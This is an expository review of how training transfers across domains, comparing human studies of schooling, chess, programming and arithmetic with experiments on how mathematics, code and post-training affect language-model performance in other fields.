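# Transfer of Reasoning Across Domains and the Role of Formal Training in AI Capability

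## What transfer of reasoning means and how it is measured

Transfer is the change that training on one kind of task causes in performance on another. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, largely because schools depend on it. Few pupils will use quadratic equations at work, but their teachers hope that learning algebra will still benefit them. AI researchers now study transfer in language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text.

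A developer might train such a model further on only mathematics and find that it then answers legal questions better. The model may have learned to reason in a way that applies to both statutes and equations. It may instead have learned something narrower that helps in both subjects, such as writing out the steps before committing to an answer. Or it may only have learned to end with one clearly marked answer that a grading program can find, in which case it is no better at law. Any of these would raise the legal score, but they lead to different expectations about how the model will perform in medicine, planning, or any other domain the developer has not yet tested.

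A domain is a group of tasks that share subject matter and methods, such as mathematics, law or programming. Transfer between tasks can be positive, zero or negative. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review chapter on training for performance, describes the usual measure as the gain or loss in speed or accuracy when people learn a second task, compared with learning it without the earlier one. Researchers also classify transfer by distance. Near transfer is between tasks that share much content or method, and far transfer is between tasks that share little. *Cognitive Training*, a review of attempts to raise general ability through exercises, gives the example of algebra helping with geometry for near transfer and with Chinese for far transfer.

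Most cases are harder to classify. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of brain-training trials with older adults, reports no known official method for deciding whether a test counts as near or far, and relies on rules of thumb. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that this lack of clear criteria had kept a century of debate from making progress, because researchers were comparing studies that differed in several ways at once. They proposed nine dimensions. Three concern what transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of improvement (such as speed or accuracy), and how much the learner has to remember unprompted. The other six concern the distance between the training and the test: subject, physical setting, time elapsed, purpose, social setting, and format (such as learning from a lecture and then writing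 an essay).

Some of these dimensions, such as physical setting, mean little for a language model, but subject, purpose and format still apply. Moving from multiple-choice mathematics to a multiple-choice law exam changes the subject but not the format, so a good result is weak evidence about how the model would draft a contract. Barnett and Ceci concluded that it is a mistake to look for one overall size of far transfer. In their view, the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions, but nobody had tested the conditions that matter for many of the key questions.

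### Formal discipline and identical elements

Most of the argument about transfer in models is still organised around two old hypotheses about people. According to the older one, formal discipline, hard subjects such as Latin and geometry strengthen general faculties (reasoning, memory, attention) that then serve in any field. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, two American psychologists, rejected this in 1901. Under their theory of identical elements, as the National Academies chapter summarises it, the amount of transfer between two tasks depends on how many components they share.

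In one of Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. Their accuracy improved, but only part of the improvement carried over to other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed that part to specific things people had learned, such as a remembered standard of size (this triangle is about as big as that rectangle) or a habit of adding a little to correct for guessing low. They saw no sign that a general ability to estimate had improved.

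The theory of formal discipline predicts that a demanding geometry course improves a person's reasoning about contracts, politics and machinery. The theory of identical elements predicts that the course improves surveying, but helps with contracts only to the extent that reading a contract uses something the student practised in the course, such as checking that a conclusion follows from the stated conditions.

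The predictions for a language model are similar, but their practical consequences are larger. If the formal discipline theory is right, formal training (deliberate training on material with explicit rules and checkable answers, which for models means mathematics, code and logic) should raise scores in law or medicine even when it includes neither. If the identical elements theory is right, the gain should shrink as the training material overlaps less with the tested field, and at some point vanish. General competence would then have to come mostly from broad training data, the large mixed collection of text from which a model first learns, because it contains the components of so many different fields.

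A well-known case from memory training counts against the idea that exercise strengthens the mind like a muscle. A later National Academies book on how people learn describes a college student who practised recalling strings of digits for more than a year and went from about seven digits to over seventy. His memory for letters stayed at about seven. He knew many winning times from famous races and had learned to group digits into times, which doesn't help with letters.

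The theory of identical elements is also weak, because it has no general definition of an element. A researcher who observes transfer and then infers which elements produced it is arguing in a circle. Researchers can avoid this circularity by naming the elements beforehand, as John Anderson and his colleague Singley did in a 1989 experiment reported in the National Academies chapter. They wrote down 107 rules that together could simulate the use of three text-editing programs. Some rules were common to all three programs and others were particular to one. They then taught people the programs in different orders. As predicted, the time people saved on the second program depended on how many of its rules they had already acquired.

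Elements can also be quite abstract. In another experiment in the same chapter, bilingual speakers repeated a sentence twelve times in one language, getting faster, and then said it just as fast in the other language, although the mouth movements were entirely different. They had practised the meaning rather than the movements. Allowing elements this abstract makes the two hypotheses harder to distinguish. If "check each step against the conditions" counts as an element, then mathematics and law share an element, and the identical-elements hypothesis is compatible with much of what formal discipline promised. It seems more useful to ask how abstract the shared elements can be before a learner stops carrying them over.

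Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They sorted 2,000 problems into four groups by crossing two topics, probability and combinatorics (counting arrangements), with two methods. One method is to find a quantity that stays constant while other things change, and the other is to count the same collection in two ways. They trained a separate copy of a model on each group. For each target group, they compared the copy trained on the target's method but the other topic with the copy trained on the target's topic but the other method. Each group was the target once, so a group with unusually good examples helped each side of the comparison once and could not bias the average.

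Across five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training on problems that shared the target's method beat training on problems that shared its topic by 10.8 percentage points on average, and by 14.3 points in a repeat with other topics and methods. The same-topic problems were worded more like the targets, so surface resemblance does not explain the result. One model, Qwen3-4B, did 6.3 points worse on average after same-topic training than with no extra training, which is negative transfer between problems on the same topic. These results fit the theory of identical elements well, provided that methods count as elements. They come only from mathematics and from small models trained on 450 worked examples each, so they support near transfer but leave the legal questions open.

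The elements are harder to identify when the domains are more distant. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis, that office tasks and programming both require a worker to break up large goals, gather evidence from scattered files, handle requirements that interact, and get early steps right because later ones depend on them. The researchers built the office tasks around these demands, which partly answers the circularity objection, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of any single demand.

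### Where formal training enters a model

Developers train current language models in stages, all of which include mathematics and code. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific documents, code and other text. Broad data dominate this stage, but the team adjusted the proportions of web text, and the mixture that worked best in their trials gave science, mathematics and software much more weight than they have on the web.

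A shorter stage, called midtraining, followed, using 100 billion tokens of more selective material. About 19 per cent of this material was mathematics and 20 per cent was code. About 8 per cent was written-out reasoning, much of it about mathematics and code, while ordinary web pages and scientific documents together made up about a third. Further training on long documents completed the base model, meaning the model as it stood before the training step under study.

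Post-training then shapes the base model with chosen examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates worked answers. Many developers add a round of preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers and receives a reward when they pass an automatic check. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of an earlier and smaller model in the same series, describes what each stage optimises. Midtraining and SFT both penalise the model for giving low probability to the actual next token, but SFT counts only the tokens of the answer. In that study, the RLVR reward is the checker's score multiplied by ten, with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the RLVR tasks are mathematics problems and instructions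 whose fulfilment a program can verify. Because RLVR needs a checker, it relies heavily on formal subjects.

Post-training comes after pretraining, which complicates any comparison with schooling. A pupil who starts geometry may have seen no proofs, but a base model that starts "mathematics-only" post-training has already been trained on more mathematics than a person could read in a lifetime, and on a great deal of law. Such an experiment therefore measures the effect of adding formal training to a model that has already been trained on both.

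### What a sound test needs

To show that mathematics training improved a model's legal answers, an experimenter needs to know how the model would have done without it. Extra training of any sort can change a score, so comparing with the base model is not enough. Suppose the base model gets 40 per cent on a law test and a copy trained on mathematics gets 52. If a second copy, trained for just as long on ordinary web text, gets 47, then 5 of the 12 points gained are due to the mathematics training.

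Ettinger and colleagues used this kind of control when they chose some of their midtraining data. They trained one copy of the model on five billion tokens of candidate material mixed with five billion of web text, and another on ten billion tokens of web text alone. The copy trained on quiz questions rewritten from Reddit threads scored 3 points higher than that control on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For the mathematics sets, however, the team reported gains over the model before any of the extra training. One set's 18.5-point gain on MATH, a collection of competition problems, therefore includes whatever improvement extra training on any text would have brought, while the 3-point gain on MMLU does not.

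The test must also come from a held-out domain, one that the training step under study left out. *Rethinking transfer a simple proposal with multiple implications* gives the basic reason for testing beyond the training material, which is that ways of learning that look equivalent on a memory test can look quite different on a test of transfer. But a test in one domain may also require skills from another. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, reanalysed a trial that randomly assigned thirty American primary schools to a reading programme or a control group. The programme raised mathematics scores more than a year after it ended. This looks like far transfer, but the state mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, and better reading accounted for about half of the effect. That share rests on statistical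 assumptions, because the trial randomised the programme and not reading skill itself. Similarly, a law test with many questions about calculating damages would make a mathematics-trained model look better at legal reasoning than it is.

Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, is another problem. A model that has seen the questions can recall the answers, and further training may do little more than improve that recall. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which midtraining data contained the test and spurious rewards then raised scores as much as rewards for correct answers did. For their own RLVR experiments, they removed material that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining data. Searching for exact copies does not detect every way that training can make a test familiar. For one midtraining set, the same team generated 100 new problems modelled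 on each of the 7,500 in MATH's training portion. This is legitimate and leaks no test items, but MATH no longer tests a model trained on that set on unfamiliar mathematics.

Checks like these require access to the training data. The companies behind the strongest commercial systems do not release theirs, and neither do the makers of many models that anyone can download. Most of the controlled evidence on transfer therefore comes from small open models, and researchers usually have to infer whether it holds for much larger ones.

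Finally, experimenters have to separate better reasoning from better presentation. Suppose a base model reaches the right conclusion on 60 of 100 legal questions, but the grading program cannot find the answer in 15 of those responses, so the model scores 45. If mathematics training then teaches it to mark its final answer, it can score 60 even though its reasoning has not improved. Goudarzi and colleagues warn that the low base scores in their experiment partly reflect prompt format and answer extraction. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which fixing the prompt template improved scores more than reinforcement learning did. To control for this, experimenters can regrade the base model's answers by hand, show it a few correctly formatted examples before the test, or train a control copy on the answer format alone.

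An unfamiliar answer format can also hide a model's reasoning ability. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had largely sound ideas about how to prove simple logical statements but often made errors when writing the proofs in an unfamiliar formal language, even though it closely resembled languages common in their training data. The paper classifies many of these errors as failures of near transfer. Test results are similarly ambiguous in studies of people. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* notes that a gain on a task similar to the trained one can come from a strategy picked up in training or from a real improvement in the underlying skill.

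### Gains in points and gains in proportion

Even in a clean experiment, which model appears to have improved more can depend on how the gain is calculated. Suppose training raises one model's score on a law test from 10 to 20 per cent and another's from 60 to 70. Both gained 10 percentage points. Relative to its starting score, the first model improved by 100 per cent and the second by about 17 per cent. Counting errors reverses the order. The first model's errors fell from 90 in a hundred answers to 80, a drop of about 11 per cent, while the second's fell from 40 to 30, a drop of 25 per cent.

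None of these measures is the correct one, but relative gains need the most care, because a low starting score makes almost any improvement look large. Format problems are also most likely when the starting score is low. Guessing on a four-option test earns 25 per cent, so a model that scores 10 per cent is probably failing to answer in the expected form. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its Transferability Index from relative gains. In one of its comparisons, a single planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent, outweighs the other three tests in its group combined. Reporting the starting score next to every gain lets readers see when this has happened.

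## Studies of people: schooling, market arithmetic and training trials

School is the largest programme of formal training most people go through, so it is a natural place to look for transfer. People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but this correlation alone does not show that schooling raises scores, because children who score well also tend to stay in education longer. Researchers do not randomly assign children to miss a year of school, so they have looked for rules and reforms that gave some people more schooling than others for reasons unrelated to ability.

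### What a year of school adds

Most school systems admit children by date of birth. Where the cut-off is 1 September, a child born on 31 August starts school a year earlier than a child born two days later. If researchers test both at age ten, the difference in their scores should come from the extra year of school. Few children have birthdays that close to the cut-off, so researchers use whole grades. They plot scores against age within each grade to see what children gain from growing older. Then, to estimate the effect of schooling, they measure the jump in scores from the oldest children in one grade to the youngest in the grade above. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) describes the best-known study of this kind, which covered more than 12,000 Israeli children. Schooling raised scores on all twelve tests, and a year of school raised them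 about twice as much as a year of age.

A second comparison uses reforms of compulsory schooling, such as Norway's increase from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Some districts changed earlier than others, and men from all of them later took the same intelligence test on entering military service. Many pupils would have stayed on anyway, so researchers divide the change in the average score by the change in average schooling. If a reform adds half a year of schooling on average and one point to the average score, the estimate is two points a year. For Norway the estimate was 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. This method assumes that the reform affected scores only through schooling, and its result applies to pupils who would otherwise have left early.

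University is voluntary, so it has no comparable reform. Researchers instead compare adults with different amounts of education, adjusting for their scores on an intelligence test they took when young.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. A year of education added an average of 5.23 IQ points in the cut-off studies, 2.06 in the reform studies, and 1.20 in the studies that adjusted for an earlier test. Several checks showed little sign that researchers had published only favourable results.

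The cut-off figure is the largest but the hardest to interpret as transfer. Those studies tested children at around age ten, while they were still at school, and 38 of the 86 estimates came from tests of material schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. A year of school raised scores by 6.23 points on these tests and by 3.84 on the others, which ranged from vocabulary to reasoning and mental speed. The effect was therefore more than half as large on tests that schools do not directly teach to, although vocabulary scores still depend a good deal on what pupils read in class.

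No study in the meta-analysis followed the cut-off effect into adulthood. The effects of the reforms do seem to last, because they were no smaller in studies that tested people later in life. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, describe a British example in which the school-leaving age rose from 14 to 15 in 1947. When researchers tested people at about 70, men subject to the new rule scored roughly half a standard deviation higher on memory and on tests of planning and attention. A standard deviation measures the spread of scores and equals 15 points on the IQ scale. The difference among women was somewhat smaller.

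*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) provides more recent cut-off evidence from 6,567 American children aged nine to eleven. A year of school added 0.22 standard deviations on tests of vocabulary and reading aloud, and 0.14 on a group of tests of memory, attention and speed. These gains equal about 3.3 and 2.1 points on the IQ scale, well below the average in the meta-analysis. The study also accounted for family circumstances and genetic variants associated with cognitive performance, and found no clear sign that schooling helped advantaged children more or less than others.

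Another approach uses inherited genetic variants instead of a reform, comparing people whose genes dispose them to longer or shorter education. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points, per year of education. This is close to the reform studies' estimates, but the method is less reliable if the same variants also affect intelligence by another route. That is a real concern because Judd and colleagues cite a genetic correlation of about 0.75 between educational attainment and cognitive ability.

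The estimate for higher education is the least reliable of the three. Suppose two children have the same test score at age ten, and one later goes to university. Test scores contain errors, and children develop at different rates, so the one who went was probably already more able by the time university began. Adjusting for the score at ten doesn't remove this difference, so it is counted as an effect of university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, pointed out that none of the studies of this kind in the meta-analysis had corrected for this.

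They reanalysed one of its datasets, with 6,766 people from a British study of everyone born in one week of 1970. The usual method gave 0.87 IQ points per year of higher education. Correcting for the unreliable childhood score reduced this to 0.36. The adult test was a short numeracy test that left people near the top no room to show further improvement, and allowing for that raised the estimate to 0.42. Adjusting for differences in family background might lower it again. The cut-off and reform estimates do not depend on childhood scores in this way, so the critique does not apply to them.

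### Specific skills or a general ability

A higher IQ score may not mean a better general ability to reason. IQ tests add up results from many smaller tests, so a pupil who has only learned more words will get a higher total. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across tests. If schooling raised whatever lies behind that factor, scores should rise on every test, especially those that depend most on it. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not check this, because most of their studies reported separate tests.

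Ritchie, Bates and Deary tested whether schooling is linked to general intelligence or only to particular skills, using data from 1,091 people from around Edinburgh. Most of them had taken an intelligence test at age 11, in a 1947 survey of Scottish schoolchildren, and all took ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers compared three statistical models of the link between years of schooling and the later scores. In the first, schooling affected scores only through the general factor. The second added direct effects on particular tests. The third had only the direct effects, and it fitted the data best.

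Eriksson's objection applies to this study too, because it also adjusts for a single childhood test. But any leftover selection should make schooling appear to raise the general factor, since abler people do better on everything. The model with no effect on the general factor fit best despite this bias. The specific effects in that model were still broad, with schooling linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to memory for stories. Schooling had no reliable link to the three tests that required people to hold or rearrange sequences in mind. An earlier study of the same people found no link between education and simple reaction time.

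Judd and colleagues found that a year of school raised American children's general-factor score by 0.136 standard deviations, which appears to contradict this. But they calculated that score from the separate tests, so it would rise if schooling improved several skills independently, even if nothing general had changed. Their result therefore fits either account. The Scottish comparison is the more direct test, though it covers one generation in one region.

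Schools often promise that pupils will learn how to learn. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* looked at how much people improved when they practised a set of cognitive tasks. More educated people improved slightly more, but education explained only about one per cent of the differences in improvement. People had chosen their own level of education, so this is weak evidence about cause, but a large effect of education on the ability to learn new tasks would probably have shown up.

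School might raise test scores in several ways that are hard to tell apart. Some lessons cover material that appears in the tests. School also gives pupils practice in concentrating, handling abstract questions and taking tests. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* adds that school may demand more memory and reasoning than the work or unemployment that would otherwise fill the time. Practice with abstract questions matters here because a lack of it affects what a reasoning test measures.

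### Reasoning from premises, with and without school

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, many of whom had never been to school. He published the results decades later, in a book translated into English as *Cognitive Development* (1976). In one problem, he told the villagers that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many would not answer, saying that they had never been there, that they had only seen black or brown bears, or that he should ask someone who had travelled. People with even a little schooling usually answered that the bears were white.

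Luria took this as evidence that schooling and collective work had changed how people think. But a person who declines to say anything about unseen bears may be following the sensible rule of vouching only for what they know. In school, pupils learn instead to answer from the premises alone, whether or not they are true.

The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tried to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia. Some Vai adults had learned to read and write a Vai script informally from friends or relatives, others had learned Arabic through religious study, and others had learned English at school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole reported that literacy in the Vai script brought no broad improvement in reasoning. It helped with tasks close to what people used it for, such as combining spoken syllables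 into words or giving the kind of clear instructions a letter needs. Schooling had wider effects, most consistently on how well people explained their answers.

Scribner's *Modes of Thinking and Ways of Speaking* (1977) had earlier examined the reasons people gave for their answers to problems like Luria's. Wrong answers came mostly from people who appealed to their own experience. When unschooled people appealed to the premises, they generally drew the right conclusion. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (2005), Dias, Roazzi and Harris told unschooled Brazilian adults that the premises described a distant planet, where everyday knowledge would not help. The adults then reasoned from the premises much more often.

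So at least part of the apparent gain in logic from schooling is familiarity with a type of question. Anyone who reads contracts or regulations needs this familiarity. But a researcher who only compared the scores of schooled and unschooled people on the original problems would greatly overestimate how much school improves people's ability to draw conclusions.

### Arithmetic in the market and in the classroom

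Children who sell goods in Indian markets get a lot of arithmetic practice, much of it without a teacher. In *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) asked whether this practice helps with school problems and whether school helps with market problems. They studied 1,436 working children and, for comparison, 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience. The researchers bought goods from the working children at markets in Kolkata and Delhi, the Deccan Herald reported.

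The researchers asked for awkward quantities so that the children could not rely on memorised prices. For example, a customer might buy 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child has to work out 16 rupees and 21 rupees, add them, and return 163 rupees. Nearly all the working children could do calculations like this in their heads. They also did well on imaginary sales and on word problems with a concrete setting. But many failed at written subtraction and division in the usual school form, although the sums were no harder than the ones they did at work. Neither help from other people, the stress of an unfamiliar test, nor the lack of a reward explained the difference.

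The schoolchildren did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1 per cent solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. They relied on slow written methods and could not combine different operations, which sellers have to do all the time.

Both groups were doing nearly the same arithmetic, but they may have been thinking about it differently. A young seller finds the price of 800 grams by taking a round quantity and adjusting it, while a pupil sets out digits in columns and follows a procedure, so the theory of identical elements would predict limited transfer in both directions. The study is observational, however, and the difference between the groups may partly reflect who was in them. Families do not decide at random which children work, and some of the working children also attended school. These facts cannot easily explain why the same child succeeds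 at the stall and fails on the worksheet.

### Training trials and their control groups

Trials can assign training at random, which solves the selection problem, but they also need a suitable comparison group. Suppose that children who take chess lessons gain five points on a reasoning test over a term, while classmates with no extra activity gain two. The three-point difference may not be due to chess, because the chess players also had an enthusiastic instructor, a break from routine and perhaps a feeling that the adults expected them to improve. An active control group gets the same things from another activity, such as draughts. If the draughts players also gain five points, the three-point advantage did not come from chess itself.

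Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?*, combined 24 studies and found an average advantage of about a third of a standard deviation for pupils taught chess. Hardly any of the studies had an active control group, and the authors warned that the benefit might not be due to chess. The same year, Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues reported a trial in 100 English primary schools, *Chess in Schools*. A year after the lessons ended, pupils in the chess schools did no better in mathematics than those in the other schools.

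Results for music training are similar. In a later meta-analysis of 54 studies, Sala and Gobet (2020) found a small average benefit for children's cognitive and school performance, which fell to about zero in studies that assigned children at random and gave the control group another activity. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications on training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People improved on tasks like the ones they had practised, but showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when compared with control groups given another activity. Gilbert and Kim cite another meta-analysis that found the same pattern for executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control their attention.

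Programming looks more promising, and it is the closest human equivalent to training a model on code. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019) gathered 105 studies in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* and found that learning to program improved programming-related skills by 0.75 standard deviations and other skills by 0.47. Of the other skills, creative thinking, mathematics and awareness of one's own thinking improved most, reasoning improved less, and literacy and school achievement improved least.

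An average far-transfer effect of 0.47 is large enough to be a reason for caution in itself. It is roughly three times what a year of school added on most tests in Judd's study, and few programming courses take up anything close to a school year. The effects were also significantly smaller in studies with active control groups, and smaller in unpublished work. Many of the skills tested also overlap with programming. For example, a course may use geometry to draw shapes on a screen, and the test may then ask about angles. The evidence still favours some benefit, but 0.47 is probably well above the true far-transfer effect.

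Teaching people a method of reasoning directly has worked better than relying on an activity to exercise it. Richard Nisbett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a series of studies of such teaching in the 1980s. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett found that a short session on the law of large numbers, which implies that small samples are unreliable, improved people's reasoning about everyday situations. In one experiment, the researchers telephoned students taking a statistics course, pretending to conduct a survey about sport. Students called at the end of the term were more likely than those called at the beginning to explain a player's brilliant first season partly by chance.

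Training in formal logic helped much less. Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues (1986) tested students before and after a term-long university logic course, using problems about what evidence would show that an "if–then" rule had been broken. The course made almost no difference. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) then compared postgraduate disciplines. Over two years, psychology and medical students became much better at statistical reasoning about everyday matters, but law and chemistry students did not. Law students did improve on problems about conditions and permissions, which they meet constantly. Chemistry is as rigorous as any of these subjects, so rigour cannot explain the difference. The gains seem to depend on whether a subject makes students apply the method to messy cases like those in the test.

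Mathematics has a small effect of its own. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, followed English sixth-formers for a year, some taking mathematics and others English literature. The mathematics students, whose course included no explicit teaching of logic, became better at refusing to conclude X from Y when given a rule of the form "if X then Y". The literature students did not change in this way. But the mathematics students also became, if anything, less willing to conclude "not X" from "not Y", which is valid. The students had chosen their subjects, so the difference might also reflect who takes mathematics. If the effect is real, it is modest far transfer, short of the general improvement in thinking that the theory of formal discipline predicted.

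### A reading programme that improved mathematics

The reading trial that Gilbert and Kim reanalysed is the best recent case of transfer between school subjects, partly because its designers aimed to teach general frameworks, such as how the parts of a system work together, that would help pupils make sense of new topics. Lessons taught reading through science and social studies, returning each year to related ideas with harder texts and new words. Pupils also took books home and practised with an app.

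The thirty randomised schools were in a large city in the south-eastern United States, and 2,870 pupils agreed to take part. Schools in the programme used it from the first grade, when pupils are about six. During the pandemic, the researchers gave the third-grade materials to all pupils, including those in the control schools, so the trial compares three years of the programme with one. This probably makes its effect look smaller. The analysis covers the 2,073 pupils with fourth-grade mathematics scores. Reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in the programme schools at the end of the programme, and mathematics scores were 0.14 higher a year later. Pupils in the programme schools had started slightly behind in both subjects, so chance assignment of stronger pupils to those schools does not explain the gain.

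One question from the mathematics test shows how reading could help. A cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which is 879 more than on Thursday, and the pupil has to find Thursday's order. The answer takes a single subtraction, but a pupil who sees "more" and adds will get it wrong. Most of the difficulty is in working out what the sentence means.

Half of this mathematics gain, 0.07 standard deviations, came through better reading. Gilbert and Kim estimate that this is about a quarter of the effect of doubling the time pupils spend in mathematics lessons. Scores on broad state reading tests accounted for this half of the gain better than knowledge of the programme's topics did. Gilbert and Kim also tested whether enjoyment of reading or social and emotional skills explained any of the mathematics gain, and neither did.

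The trial did not randomise reading skill itself, so a hidden trait that raised both reading and mathematics could make the route through reading look more important than it is. Gilbert and Kim calculated that such a trait would need a correlation of 0.34 with both subjects, after allowing for pupils' earlier scores and background, to make the link between reading and mathematics statistically non-significant. That threshold is hard to reach, though executive function might come close. They also lacked results for individual test questions, so they could not check whether pupils gained more on word problems than on plain sums, as their explanation predicts.

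How much of the gain counts as far transfer depends on the definition. All of it counts if transfer means any improvement in a subject the programme did not teach. Gilbert and Kim prefer to count the half that came through reading, since pupils were applying a learned skill in a new setting. A stricter reader might say that understanding a word problem is still reading, and count only the other half. The estimate for that half was too uncertain to rule out zero on its own, although the researchers got a slightly better fit to the data by including it.

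Studies of other programmes support this result. Gilbert and Kim cite a Californian reform of reading instruction that raised third-grade reading by 0.14 standard deviations and mathematics by 0.11. They also cite a randomised trial in which lessons on how texts are organised improved word-problem solving by about half a standard deviation immediately afterwards. Reading may transfer more than most school skills because almost every other subject uses it.

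### From people to language models

In people, transfer is common when training supplies something the new task directly uses and the learner has practised it in varied settings. It is rare when people train on a single activity in the hope that effort alone will strengthen the mind. This pattern favours the theory of identical elements over that of formal discipline, provided that elements include methods as abstract as "small samples are unreliable". But the strongest evidence of broad gains comes from school, which combines formal training with years of wide exposure to language and facts. None of the natural experiments separates the two, so they cannot show whether the formal training or the breadth produces the gains.

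With a model, researchers can separate them by training two identical copies on different material, which no school system can do with pupils, and by choosing what the model reads from the start.

A difference in prior exposure also weakens the comparison with AI models. The young sellers in Kolkata had hardly used written classroom methods, and the schoolchildren had never run a stall. A model has usually been trained on both kinds of arithmetic before post-training starts, just as it has been trained on both mathematics and law.

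The human results therefore do not predict how much transfer to expect from a model after pretraining, especially from the strongest commercial systems, which have had the widest training. A model that has not yet been trained on a wide range of text is more like a pupil. Researchers can train it on a little code or logic first and see what difference this makes later.

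## Pretraining experiments with code, formal languages and abstract procedures

In a pretraining experiment, researchers train several models of the same size and design from scratch, each on a different mixture of data, and test them on tasks outside the material they varied. If the models trained on more code are better at arithmetic, the code is the likely cause. Comparing finished models from different companies cannot show this, because those models also differ in size, training method and much else.

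Researchers can add new material to the pretraining data or substitute it for some of the existing data. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) tested both approaches with code in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* Their baseline model trained on 132 billion tokens of English web text. To test substitution, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens but replaced some of the text with code, so a half-code model trained on 66 billion tokens of each. To test addition, they kept all the text and added up to 132 billion tokens of code.

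Replacing text with code keeps the total number of training tokens fixed, so a better score cannot come from longer training, but a worse one may come from the missing text. Adding code keeps all the text but lengthens training, which usually helps by itself. Petty and colleagues controlled for this by also training text-only models on the larger totals, so they could compare a model trained on 132 billion tokens each of text and code with one trained on 264 billion tokens of text.

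### What code improves and what it makes worse

An early experiment seemed to show that adding code to the training data could help a model more than making it larger. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model of 2.6 billion parameters on about 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python code. They compared it with two existing models, of 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, that had trained on text alone. The model trained with code beat the 13-billion-parameter model on five of six tests.

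Two of those five tests were about code. On the other three, the margins were narrow: 28.7 against 27.0 per cent on questions from China's judicial examination, 46.1 against 45.2 on science questions, and 36.1 against 35.5 on analogies. The large model won on logic, by 45.5 to 40.9. Those logic scores match 10 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so a single question may have separated the two models.

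The comparison also did not control for extra training. Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code had trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion, and that the models' designs and settings differed slightly. The larger text-only model, with 13 billion parameters, was especially short of data. It had about two training tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb recommends about 20. It therefore had little chance to benefit from its size, so the result is weak evidence that code can make up for scale in a well-trained model.

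In *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues held the total amount of data fixed, with models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters. Petty and colleagues say the two teams' results largely agree. Both found that models' world knowledge got worse as the share of code rose, and Aryabumi and colleagues found that performance on natural-language tasks declined once code exceeded a quarter of the data.

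Petty and colleagues trained five 374-million-parameter models on each mixture of code and text, each from a different random starting point. Code helped most when the answer had to be in a formal notation. In one test, the model must translate a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formula like eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake(on = bed)). The test sentences put familiar phrases in positions where the model has not seen them before. When code replaced text in the training data, the fitted trend in accuracy on these harder cases rose by about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. More code made almost no difference to how often the brackets balanced, so the improvement came from working out more accurately who did what in the sentence.

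Arithmetic improved too, especially with long numbers. When code replaced text, the scores peaked at 40 to 50 per cent code and then tended to fall.

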